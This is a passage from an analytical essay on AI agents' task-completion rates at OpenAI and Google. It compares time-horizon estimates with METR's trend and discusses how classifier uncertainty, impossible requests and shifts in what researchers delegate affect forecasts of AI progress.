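| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. Because these rates differ so much, a single time horizon for "AI research" may describe few of the tasks it averages over.

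The classifier makes the results less certain than METR's, which come from tasks with defined answers. If it classified 80 out of 100 tasks and marked 40 of them as successful, the reported success rate would be 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on the 20 unclassified tasks. TechRadar also reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If newer agents present their work more convincingly, a classifier could overstate their progress.

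OpenAI's data also cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate to agents. In September, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. The data are closer to real work than a benchmark is, but they leave out most of the kind of judgement that METR found models were worst at.

### Naam's 16-minute horizon

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these data discredit the well-known charts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he raises their success rates to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google, which published similar data when it released Gemini 4 Argon, is about nine minutes. Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, and METR had to omit most of the key evidence from its study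 at Anthropic.

Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons he would expect the companies' models to have on METR's tasks. He infers those horizons from ECI scores, using the rule that the horizon doubles with every five points. This gives nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his figures for the two companies. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show how its horizon changed.

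Part of the 33-fold gap may come from differences in measurement. The nine-hour figure is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times his OpenAI figure. METR also times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced insider would take, measuring both horizons against the same kind of worker would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and still finds a large gap. OpenAI's posts describe the estimate only as the time a human would take, so the right correction is unclear.

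Growth matters more, and OpenAI's headline rates allow a rough check. Take the geometric middle of each range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task length. For each month, draw METR's straight line in log-odds through the two success rates and read off the horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 3.8 months |
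| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data can therefore show rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate used. At 35% success the horizon doubles about as fast as METR's latest trend, while at 80% it hardly moves. The line has become flatter, with each doubling of task length lowering the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March but only 0.46 in October. Agents improved a great deal on tasks that take people several hours, but the line implies that they improved very little on tasks that take a few minutes.

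The 80% row is by far the least reliable, because it extends the line to tasks much shorter than two hours. If October's success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months, while the 50% horizon would change by only eight minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the success rates first. OpenAI's charts also cover shorter tasks, which should make his estimate of the level more reliable than this one.

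An 80% horizon is also sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfil. If a tenth of the requests were impossible and we count only the rest, the same calculation gives 15 minutes in March and 26 in October, a doubling time of about nine months. If a fifth were impossible, no model could ever reach 80% on the full set. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for impossible requests, but its correct size is uncertain, and so is the resulting growth rate.

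Going from 16 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would get there in mid-2029, so a very short 80% horizon today is compatible with fairly early dates. At 19 months per doubling, it would take until about 2041. Naam's conclusion that the forecasts are badly wrong therefore depends on the slow growth he reports, which he measured over only four months. On METR's trend, the horizon would double little more than once in that time, and a change of three percentage points in a single success rate moved the 80% horizon by three quarters of a doubling. OpenAI also tightened its research environments in July and August after the Hugging Face incident, which may have made some tasks harder for agents to complete.

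The success rate a forecaster should use depends on the work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that for work such as making a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative. Low success rates are also valuable, though less so, wherever a person can easily check the result and discard failures. An agent that handles customers' payments needs a success rate far above 80%. OpenAI's researchers evidently find unreliable agents very useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

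### When people change what they delegate

As agents improve, people give them different work, so a success rate on real tasks in October doesn't measure the same thing as one in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned, for this reason, that its estimated success rates for coding agents don't isolate changes in capability.

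If researchers assign harder tasks over time, the overall success rate understates how much the agents have improved. The published rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Suppose that in March 80% of these tasks were routine, and the agents succeeded on 27% of the routine tasks and 7% of the hard ones. By October they succeeded on 62% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones, but researchers now assigned equal numbers of each. With March's mix of tasks, the October rate would have been about 56% instead of 46%.

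OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. OpenAI reports each range of task lengths separately, so longer tasks alone don't lower the published rates. The rates fall only if tasks of the same estimated length become harder. That is plausible for higher-level work, but OpenAI's length estimates can't show it.

The mix could also have shifted toward work on which agents succeed more often. Between January and August, use of agents grew especially strongly for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table above. If a team at first delegated only serving code, at 25% success, and then moved 39% of its requests to monitoring, at 79%, its overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Real teams didn't change their habits that abruptly,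 and the growth in monitoring may have involved tasks of other lengths. Still, a change in what teams delegate could explain much of the reported rise, just as it could hide a larger one.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving each new model the same fixed sample of past requests. It would have to preserve the code and data as they were when each request was made, and decide how to score tasks on which the original agent had needed help. The sample would be a benchmark, with the usual risks of leaks and saturation, but it would consist of work that researchers had wanted done.
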